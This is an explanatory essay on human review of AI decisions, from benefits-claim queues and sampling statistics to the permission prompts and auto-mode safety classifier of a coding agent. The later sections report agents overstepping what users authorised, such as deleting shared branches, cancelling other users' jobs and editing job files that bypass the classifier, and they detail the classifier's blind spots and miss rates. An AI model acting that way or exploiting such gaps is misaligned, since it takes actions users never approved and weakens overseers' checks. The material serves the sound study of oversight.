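# Human review of AI decisions: working single cases, monitoring populations, and the queue of flagged items

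## Two jobs: reviewing cases and monitoring populations

Human review of AI decisions means having people check an automated system's decisions and correct its mistakes. Automated systems now pay benefits, read scans, remove posts, stop bank transfers and write code, and they handle far more items than any staff could read. Organisations therefore divide the checking into two jobs. In case review, a person examines one item and decides, approves or overturns its outcome. In population monitoring, people watch rates, samples and patterns across all of a system's decisions, and they change the system rather than individual outcomes. A review queue usually sits between the two jobs. It is an ordered list of items that software, a rule or a user has flagged for a person to examine. An unflagged item takes effect as the software left it, quite possibly without a human ever looking at it.

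### What each job can see and change

A benefits agency might use software that settles 1,000,000 claims a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong. A case reviewer opens one claim and sees the pay stubs, the household details and the amount the software calculated. She can change that amount before the money goes out or reopen the claim afterwards. She is good at finding errors that show in the file, such as a wage typed with an extra digit, but she can't detect a skewed refusal rate. For example, the software might refuse applicants from one county twice as often as equally poor applicants from the next. Each refusal may look defensible on its own, because the documents were thin or the rent was unclear, and the problem appears only when someone examines several thousand of them together.

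The monitor sees the refusal rate for each county, the error rate for each type of claim, and the jump in both after last month's software update. The monitor can have the model retrained, rewrite a rule or switch the software off. But monitoring alone doesn't get money to a family whose claim the software has already refused. To help that family, somebody has to reopen the claim, which is case review.

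*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, divides oversight into three layers and illustrates each with an example from radiology. Real-time oversight means halting, changing or overriding single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight means watching the task over many outputs and then recalibrating, redesigning or retraining the system, or changing how the people around it work. A system designer does this by watching for drift in the model over many scans and eventually retraining it. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts, as when a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

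Real-time oversight is roughly case review, and systemic oversight is population monitoring. Compliance oversight involves both, because the officer in the example reads individual reports but the order to retrain changes the system for everybody. Gaube and colleagues add that these are roles and that one person may fill several, so the radiologist who overrides an output can also report the pattern to people who can fix the model. Reporting it matters because a correction that stays in one patient's file doesn't help the next patient.

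### In, on and over the loop

The more familiar terms, which put a human in, on or over "the loop", have a muddled history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses serve as training data. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept the phrase in some contexts but not for the decision systems that organisations mostly deploy today. They think that the phrase, when applied to those systems, suggests safety while hiding what the human does and achieves, much as greenwashing misleads people about environmental impact.

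Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to clarify the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" by asking what happens if the human does nothing. If no decision can be made without her, she is in the loop, and they compare her to a gate. If the decision goes ahead by default but she can stop or alter it, she is on the loop, and they compare her to a switch. They argue that the human's role differs in kind between "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", which an older scale of automation levels places only one step apart.

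They also sort people on the loop by timing. Someone who watches live can intervene before an output takes effect. Someone who reads the logs every evening or audits every week can only change how the system behaves in future. Someone who sets limits in advance shapes decisions that nobody will watch. Their example is a self-driving car's emergency brake. It acts too fast for any driver to correct, but a person can adjust its trigger distance beforehand.

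A single review queue combines several of these arrangements. If the benefits agency holds every flagged claim until a reviewer signs it off, that reviewer is in the loop for flagged claims. Unflagged claims meet no gate, and nobody stands at a switch for them either; the only human influence on them comes from whoever chose the threshold beforehand or audits the logs later. So the agency can truthfully say that it has a human in the loop while the great majority of its claims go past no human. (A reviewer who reverses a wrong refusal a week after it took effect fits the scheme less neatly. She corrects one outcome, as a case reviewer does, but too late to count as either a gate or a live switch.)

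The term "over the loop" comes closest to population monitoring. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, used it for a supervisory role in the 2020 edition of its AI governance framework. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank chose this approach for an anti-money-laundering model, leaving decisions about transactions to the model. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, uses the related term "in command" for high-level control, including over whether an organisation uses the system at all. Under this arrangement, people supervise only the system's aggregate operation.

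By contrast, in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. That is a fair argument about the items a person sees, but how many they see depends on the queue.

### How items get into a queue, and in what order

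The most obvious way for an item to enter a queue is by exceeding a score threshold. A model scores each item, for example by estimating the probability that the decision is wrong, and every item above a chosen score goes to a person. A rule sends every item that meets a fixed condition, such as "any payment above 2,000 dollars". User reports add items that someone outside the system has complained about. Random sampling adds items at a set rate, regardless of their score.

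These routes miss different errors. A threshold misses errors the model hasn't learned to flag, and a rule misses those its author didn't think of. User reports depend on someone noticing the error and minding it, so a family that gets 100 dollars too little may well complain, while one that gets 100 dollars too much probably won't. A random draw selects cases whether or not they look suspicious, so it is an inefficient way to catch errors but the natural way to estimate how common they are.

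Someone has to decide which queued items reviewers open first, such as the oldest, the highest-scoring or those involving the most money. If the staff clear the queue every month, the order only affects how long people wait, but otherwise it also determines which items get reviewed. Some organisations don't use a threshold. They rank every item and work down the list until the staff run out of time, so the cut-off depends on how many hours the staff have.

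### The arithmetic

The imaginary agency's flagging software flags 80% of the claims that are wrong (its recall) and 2% of the claims that are right (its false-alarm rate). Of all claims, 0.5% are wrong (the prevalence). A month's claims then divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Right | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 23,900 | 976,100 | 1,000,000 |

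The queue holds 23,900 claims and 4,000 of them are real errors, so its precision (the share of flagged items that are errors) is 16.7%. A reviewer sees about five sound claims for every faulty one, and long runs of false alarms are tiring. Reviewing the queue at five minutes per claim takes about 1,990 hours a month, which requires roughly fifteen people if each spends 130 hours reviewing.

The software is not an especially bad flagger, but there are 995,000 correct claims, and wrongly flagging 2% of them puts 19,900 in the queue. Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If 5% of claims were wrong, the same software would produce a queue with a precision of 68%, and if 0.1% were wrong, precision would be just under 4%. So when a manager compares the precision of two queues, or of one queue in two different years, the difference may be due entirely to prevalence.

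Now suppose the agency can pay for only 1,000 hours. Reviewers read 12,000 flagged claims and leave 11,900 unread. If they take claims in random order, they reach about 2,000 of the real errors. The software's recall is still 80%, but the operation as a whole catches about 40% of the errors, or fewer if reviewers miss some in the claims they read.

Raising the threshold would reduce the reviewers' work, but more errors would be missed. Suppose a stricter setting halves the false-alarm rate to 1% and lowers recall to 60%. The queue shrinks to 12,950 claims, the work falls to about 1,080 hours, and precision rises to 23%. Every figure a manager can read off the queue improves, but the number of missed errors, which the queue doesn't show, doubles from 1,000 to 2,000.

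It isn't an accident that the damage falls outside the queue. The two measures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{flagged errors}}{\text{all flagged items}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{flagged errors}}{\text{flagged errors} + \text{missed errors}}$$

Reviewers' ordinary work on the queue provides all the data needed to calculate precision. It is not enough to calculate recall, which also depends on how many errors are in the unflagged claims. If those claims contained 16,000 errors instead of 1,000, recall would be 20% instead of 80%, but reviewers would still spend the month on the same queue of 23,900 claims, with 4,000 errors among them.

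*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in a research setting, where a language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not remote. Its false-positive rate was below 1% in every subgroup, and most of the apparent false positives turned out to be remote when someone read them. A reviewer who checked only the postings flagged as remote would have found few errors, yet the model missed 55% of the remote jobs. Within the same subgroup, the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than those it caught. This was because the model caught short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and missed long ones that mentioned it once, and long postings tend to advertise better-paid jobs. Finding this pattern required reading the missed postings as well as counting them.

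### Sampling the unflagged items

The simplest way for the agency to look for missed errors is to read a random sample of 1,000 of the 976,100 unflagged claims, which takes about 83 hours. Roughly 0.1% of unflagged claims contain an error, so the monitor can expect to find about one. The chance of finding none is $(1 - 0.00102)^{1000}$, or about 36%. In more than a third of months, therefore, the sample will contain no errors even though there are about 1,000 among the unflagged claims.

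A sample with no errors still puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random items contain no error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 claims the bound is 0.3%, or about 2,900 missed errors. With 4,000 errors in the queue, recall could then be anywhere from 58% to 100%. A manager who reports "we checked 1,000 unflagged claims and found no problems" has shown that the queue probably catches more than half of the errors, but not that it catches nearly all of them.

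Larger samples help, but only slowly. The monitor needs to read about 2,900 claims to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 1,000 missed errors. Estimating the number of missed errors to within 20% takes about 94,000 claims and 7,800 hours, nearly four times the work of reviewing the queue.

The standard way to get more out of the same hours is to stratify. The monitor sorts the unflagged claims into groups (strata) that probably differ in error rate, for instance by how close their scores came to the threshold, and samples each group separately. If group $h$ holds $N_h$ claims and a sample of $n_h$ turns up $x_h$ errors, the estimated number of missed errors is

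$$\hat{M} = \sum_h N_h \, \frac{x_h}{n_h}$$

The overall estimate is the error rate found in each group multiplied by the size of the group, summed across groups. The weighting is essential because the sample no longer has the same make-up as the pile it came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with 20 defects among 1,000 items. A sample of 100 with the same proportions contains two defects, so a checker that misses one appears to catch only half of all defects. A sample with equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items gives a steadier estimate of the checker's detection rate, but the analyst then has to weight the results back to the real proportions.

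How many items should each group get? Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the split that makes the estimate as precise as possible for a fixed total $n$:

$$n_h = n \, \frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Here $p_h$ is the error rate in the group and $S_h$ measures how much its items vary. Larger groups and groups with more variation get more of the sample. Suppose that 50,000 of the agency's unflagged claims scored just below the threshold and contain 700 of the missed errors, while the other 926,100 contain 300. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include about 51 claims from the near-threshold group. Neyman allocation would include about 260, which reduces the chance of finding no errors from 36% to about 2%.

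The estimate improves less than that might suggest. Its standard error falls from about 990 to about 710, for a true count of 1,000, because reviewers still read so few cases from the huge low-score group that each error they find there represents about 1,250. Farahat had the same problem. The largest unflagged group accounted for most of the audit's uncertainty, and one reading in it could represent 300 records. The formula is also somewhat circular, because it requires the error rates that the monitor wants to find out. In practice, people use a pilot sample or last month's figures. Taking a zero from the pilot at face value would be a mistake, since the formula would then assign that group no sample.

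What readers know about a case can also affect their judgments. Farahat had two readers apply a written rule without seeing the salary in each posting. When a person could see the salary, the relationship between pay and their judgments of what counted as remote was about three times as steep, a difference Farahat calls only suggestive. By analogy, the agency would do well to hide the software's score from whoever checks the unflagged claims.

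### When errors share a cause

So far we have treated errors as random, but software errors often follow a pattern. A wrong entry in a rent table, or a form that the software misreads, produces the same mistake in every claim it affects. A random sample of claims still gives an unbiased estimate of the month's overall error rate, but that may be the wrong rate to measure. Suppose all 1,000 missed errors fall on 2,000 claims from people with weekly pay, half of which the software gets wrong. The monitor's sample of 1,000 will contain about two such claims. The monitor will correctly report an overall error rate of about 0.1%, even though the rate for people with weekly pay is 50%.

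Pulling 50 claims from each of 20 local offices is easier than pulling 1,000 from all over the country, but it gives less information because claims from one office tend to go wrong together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per batch and $\rho$ is the correlation between items in a batch. With $m = 50$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9, so the 1,000 claims give about as much information as 170 independent ones, and the rule-of-three bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1.8%. Sampling from only one period can mislead in the same way, since a clean sample from the first week of the month is no evidence about a rent table that someone breaks in the second.

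When errors share a cause, tracing the cause of one can lead the monitor to all the others. Once somebody works out that weekly pay is causing errors, a database query brings up all 2,000 weekly-pay claims, and reviewers can go through them in about 167 hours. Those claims contain 1,000 errors, far more than a random sample of the same size would find. This is probably the best reason for reviewers and monitors to share what they find, since it takes a reviewer to see why a particular claim went wrong and a monitor to find the rest.

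### Food assistance: a simulation with and without ordinary review

SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, does both jobs. Each month, state auditors monitor the population by thoroughly investigating a random sample of households that receive benefits, with new interviews and new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. In some places, experienced staff also review individual cases before the money goes out, but no state has the staff to do this thoroughly for everyone. From October 2027, a 2025 law will require states with an error rate of 6% or more to pay at least 5% of their benefit costs themselves.

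*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates three ways to decide what reviewers should check. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by the probability of an error, and reviewers search chosen parts of each case, starting with the highest-risk cases. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the pay stub. Reviewers check only those flags, starting with the type of error that has cost the state the most. In combined review, reviewers first check the AI flags in order of case risk, then search the unflagged cases in the ordinary way.

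Chohlas-Wood used federal audit records, training the risk model on data from 2022 and 2023 and testing all three methods on data from 2024. Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 started at or above the 6% line.

| | Assumed time per check | Assumed chance that a check corrects a real error | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | 10 minutes per part of a case | 50% | 25 of 27 |
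| AI flags only | 5 minutes per flag | 80% | 19 of 27 |
| Combined | as above, by type of check | as above, by type of check | 26 of 27 |

In the 25 jurisdictions where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review cost about seven times as much as combined review at the median. AI-only review was sometimes the cheapest, but it could reduce the error rate only so far. In California it got the rate under 6% with little staff time. In Massachusetts the rate was still above 6% after AI-only review had caught every error it could detect. The remaining errors were those that leave no trace in the file. Software can compare a pay stub with the amount a caseworker entered, but it has nothing to compare when an applicant never mentioned a job. Combined review sends people into the unflagged cases, where an ordinary search has some chance of finding such errors.

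Chohlas-Wood simulated the AI flags rather than having a language model read case files. The simulation took errors that auditors had already recorded, classed some kinds as detectable, gave each detectable error an 80% chance of a flag, and added false flags until 80% of all flags were real. The imaginary agency's queue has a much smaller share of real flags. At five minutes per flag, reviewers spend a little over six minutes for each real error when precision is 80%, and thirty minutes when it is 16.7%. Chohlas-Wood varied the detection rate but kept precision at 80%, so the sevenfold saving depends partly on a precision that a live system might not reach. The cost estimates also leave out building the tool and correcting the errors, and they assume that a state picks the best set of things to check with hindsight. Chohlas-Wood treats the reliability of AI flags in practice as an open question.

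The result about coverage looks more robust than the result about cost. Depending on which errors AI was assumed to detect, the AI-only count ranged from 14 to 27 jurisdictions, while the combined count stayed between 25 and 27. Agencies usually don't know how much their flagger misses, so they are safer with some review of unflagged cases. Chohlas-Wood could simulate missed errors only because auditors had been drawing households at random, flagged or not, and recording the errors they found.

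### The task and the settings around it

A case reviewer judges whether a single item is wrong. How much good her judgments do depends on the threshold, the sampling rate, the staffing and the review exceptions, which someone else has usually chosen. Review exceptions are rules that exempt a class of items from ordinary review or give it a different one. Baum and Laux treat setting such limits as a separate kind of oversight. The person who sets them asks whether the range of permissible decisions is narrow enough, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable.

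Staffing affects reviewers most directly. EDPS holds the organisation responsible for giving reviewers enough time, and mentions content moderators who must judge a flagged item within seconds. It also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records against welfare claims between 2016 and 2019 and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without a proper review. In Poland's employment service, advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support. But their workloads were excessive and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so, as in Australia, being better at spotting errors would have made little difference.

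It is easy to lose track of who is responsible for the settings. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, writing down the roles and decision thresholds exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The sampling rate is especially easy to neglect, because it can be zero without anyone deciding that it should be, and the people who work on the queue don't complain when it is.

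Exceptions are even harder for reviewers to notice from the cases they work on. Suppose the imaginary agency exempts 5% of its claims from flagging, perhaps because they come from a trusted partner organisation, and those claims go wrong as often as the rest. The queue shrinks by about 1,200 items, including 200 real errors that reviewers could have caught. Precision stays at 16.7%, and although the reviewers have slightly less to do, they can't find out why from the claims they open.

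## Coding agents: from approving each action to watching the session

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It reads files, edits them, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. The permission prompt shows the pending action, which doesn't run until the user approves it. This is a very pure form of case review, and Baum and Laux would call the user a gate.

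The volume of prompts is unusual, though. A developer can face dozens or hundreds in a day, often in the middle of other work, and most concern harmless commands such as running a test. Few actions are filtered out beforehand, so the queue holds a large share of what the agent does and has very low precision. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

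Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't prove this by itself, because if one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of prompts. Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

### From approving to interrupting

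Users can also switch on full auto-approval, let the agent work and interrupt it if they dislike what they see. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers at the company compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user cuts in.)

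Anthropic interprets the two increases together as a change of strategy. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent, because they have already had the chance to reject each action. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, so on this interpretation they are still overseeing it.

That is plausible, but the data also fit less flattering explanations. The data include only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was running about five a day and may have differed from the average user from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each step.

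An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have done that. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and usage logs can't show whether they were watching. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in a heading about the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

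Anthropic's own staff seem to have intervened less over time. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. Unlike the interrupt rate, this measure counts interventions per session and follows calendar time, so the two don't contradict each other. But it is hard to tell from the decline whether people were supervising well or had less to correct.

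Some items reach a person because the agent stops to ask, which in effect flags its own work for review. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Across all tasks, its most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). These stops are useful, but they can't catch mistakes the agent makes confidently, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

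### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, which here means a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as an optional research preview. An action passes through up to five steps:

1. **Allowlist.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, run at once. So do actions that match narrow rules the user has written, such as one permitting a code formatter.
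2. **In-project edits.** The agent can write and edit files inside the project folder without any check by the classifier. Anthropic's reason is that users can review such edits through version control, the software that records each change to a project and can reverse it.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and work that the agent hands to another agent. The classifier gives a single yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
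4. **Slower second look.** If the fast filter flags an action, the same model receives the same material again, this time with an instruction to reason before it decides.
5. **Return.** A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer route. After 3 consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, the system returns to the human. If the agent is running with no user present, the process ends.

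The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification couldn't influence the verdict. Without the withheld information, the classifier lacks some facts. For instance, if the user never named a particular job, it can't check whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

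The last step differs most from an ordinary review queue, such as one for benefits claims, because a flagged command goes back to the software that proposed it instead of to a reviewer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site, describes an earlier prototype that was closer to an ordinary queue, built by an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company. It used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. The engineer shelved it when auto mode came out. With auto mode, a session could collect 19 scattered blocks without falling back to manual approval, although the agent may choose to ask the user about any of them.

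### What the second look costs

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together, using three sets of actions.

| | False alarms, ordinary staff use (10,000 actions) | Misses, real overstepping (52 actions) | Misses, synthetic data leaks (1,000 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, the filter alone would stop the agent on about one in twelve harmless actions. The second look cuts that to one in 250, but it also clears some actions that the filter had correctly flagged, so misses rise from 6.6% to 17%. Raising the threshold on a queue likewise reduces false alarms but increases misses.

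The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because it is based on about 9 misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes oversteps that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss what people miss, its true miss rate is higher.

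In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. In March, it concluded that auto mode is much better than running with no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

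### Independent tests on harder cases

A few weeks later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a much worse figure in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, finding that auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions. They wrote 128 requests for four maintenance chores: deleting old branches (parallel versions of the code), cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could match and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule determined what each request authorised. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's job for that ticket, and the agent had to leave alone other jobs in the test environment with very similar names.

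The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked (160) | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| File edits, which skip the classifier (93) | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |
| All actions (253) | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Part of the gap between the 17% and 81% miss rates comes from the in-project edits. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and auto mode lets such edits through unchecked. But leaving these edits out only lowers the miss rate from 81% to 70%, so most of the gap must have another source, most likely the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which the agent had accidentally gone too far, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately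 put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They say the two rates aren't directly comparable. The miss rate should be lower than 81% for someone who gives precise instructions in a tidy project, but it may be well above 17% when the instructions are vague and the agent is working on a shared cluster.

The result is still awkward for Anthropic, because two of the four chores closely resemble examples in its March post of what auto mode should block. In the test, auto mode let through 17 of 22 unsafe branch deletions and 17 of 32 unsafe job cancellations. The test also casts doubt on the reason for exempting edits. Version control lets a person undo a bad change to source code before anyone uses it, provided that the person reads the change. It's less help when the file controls something that is already running. (The test used one agent model and simulated environments in April 2026,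 and a language model judged the actions. A human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50.)

Some commands can't be judged from their text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command might remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A person reading a permission prompt has the same difficulty as the classifier.

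Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, then gives a reviewing model a short report of the effects, and undoes everything if the model objects. On 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this system, 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the 14.8% doesn't measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. The comparison still suggests that the information a reviewer has can matter more than how strict the reviewer is.

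### The 1,053 testers

None of these tests measures how well people do. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

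The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that the testers blocked, so both blocked 137.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

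Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Even reviewers this inattentive would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed if their misses had been independent of the classifier's, but the testers caught only 6. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked less dangerous to people.

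Testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains much of this fall, but it can't explain why testers missed about 83% when they had barely started. Many seem to have treated the prompt as a button to press from the beginning, and rest breaks wouldn't prevent those early misses.

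The study is probably a poor guide to the exact human catch rate in real work, but with a gap of 800 to 6, the figures could be far off without changing the ranking. Anthropic ran the study, sells the product and used the result to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose and knew less about what was normal there. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. Each tester also met only one planted command, so the study estimates an average across people and doesn't show whether a minority of them are reliably good at catching such commands. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated (though not on what), which should have made them more careful than usual, and the commands were meant to be obvious.

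Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users choose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes production work, and an engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Manual sessions may therefore contain more serious accidents partly because more of them involve systems where a mistake can do serious damage.

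Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. A plan arrives once, describes the whole job and concerns choices on which the user has opinions. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes plan approval as moving oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where it finds users most want to exercise judgment. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one. Many rejections must come down to preference, and nobody planted dangerous steps in the plans to test whether users would catch them.

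### Planted items as a measuring tool

The experimenters knew the right answer to one prompt in each session, so they could measure whether people answered it correctly, which the 97% approval rate couldn't show. Any organisation with a review queue can use the same method by mixing known bad items into the ordinary work, without telling reviewers which they are, and counting how many they catch. The share they catch is the reviewers' own recall, which is separate from the flagging software's recall. The benefits agency's arithmetic assumed that reviewers caught every error in the claims they opened. If they caught only half, the 4,000 errors in the queue would yield 2,000 corrections.

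Pooled results become precise quickly. With 143 catches in 1,053 attempts, the 95% interval for the testers' catch rate is roughly 12% to 16%. Results for one person take longer to become precise. If a reviewer's true catch rate is 50% and she reviews 20 planted items, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so a manager can't reliably rank her against a colleague who scored 60%.

A test made up only of bad items also gives full marks to a reviewer who blocks everything. Wu and colleagues therefore paired every dangerous task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Without a report of the command's effects, their approving model blocked the command in 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them, while still blocking the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks. Tests of human reviewers need such pairs too.

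Planted items have drawbacks. They take up reviewing time, and reviewers learn from them what the organisation thinks a bad item looks like. If they are cruder than the real bad items, the measured catch rate will be too high. They also have to be harmless if approved, as they were in Anthropic's study. And they only test how reviewers handle the items they see, so finding the bad items that never reach a reviewer still requires sampling the unflagged ones.

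The method also works on software. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then retested it with a separate set that Anthropic had never had access to. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets combined fell from 12% to 7%. The separate set makes the improvement believable, since a classifier can easily learn the particular examples its makers have studied.

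### When more review makes review worse

If attention runs down, sending people more items could in principle let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr), \qquad r_{\min} = 0.2$$

A reviewer with capacity $C$ catches every dangerous action in her first $C$ reviews. After that, her chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, her chance is 60% at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onwards.

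Turan applied this to 125 agent actions he had labelled by hand, most of them hard cases. He counted 83 as dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or should never run. Rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action can run because it scores below the threshold and skips review, or because it reaches a reviewer who is too tired to stop it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of failure but increases the second.

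| Reviewer capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every level of reviewer capacity, escalating all actions is less safe than escalating about two-thirds of them. Routine actions in the queue use up attention that the reviewer needs for dangerous ones later. When Turan scored the same software on the usual assumption that the reviewer is perfect and never tires, the best-scoring policy was to escalate almost everything. The best threshold therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the software, and a team can't know it without measuring its reviewers.

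This result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that its shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The Anthropic testers' results give some support to the downward slope, but fresh testers caught only about 17%, while Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything. He also acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the model understates how much danger gets through. Reliability in the model depends only on the running total of reviews, so a night's sleep wouldn't restore it.

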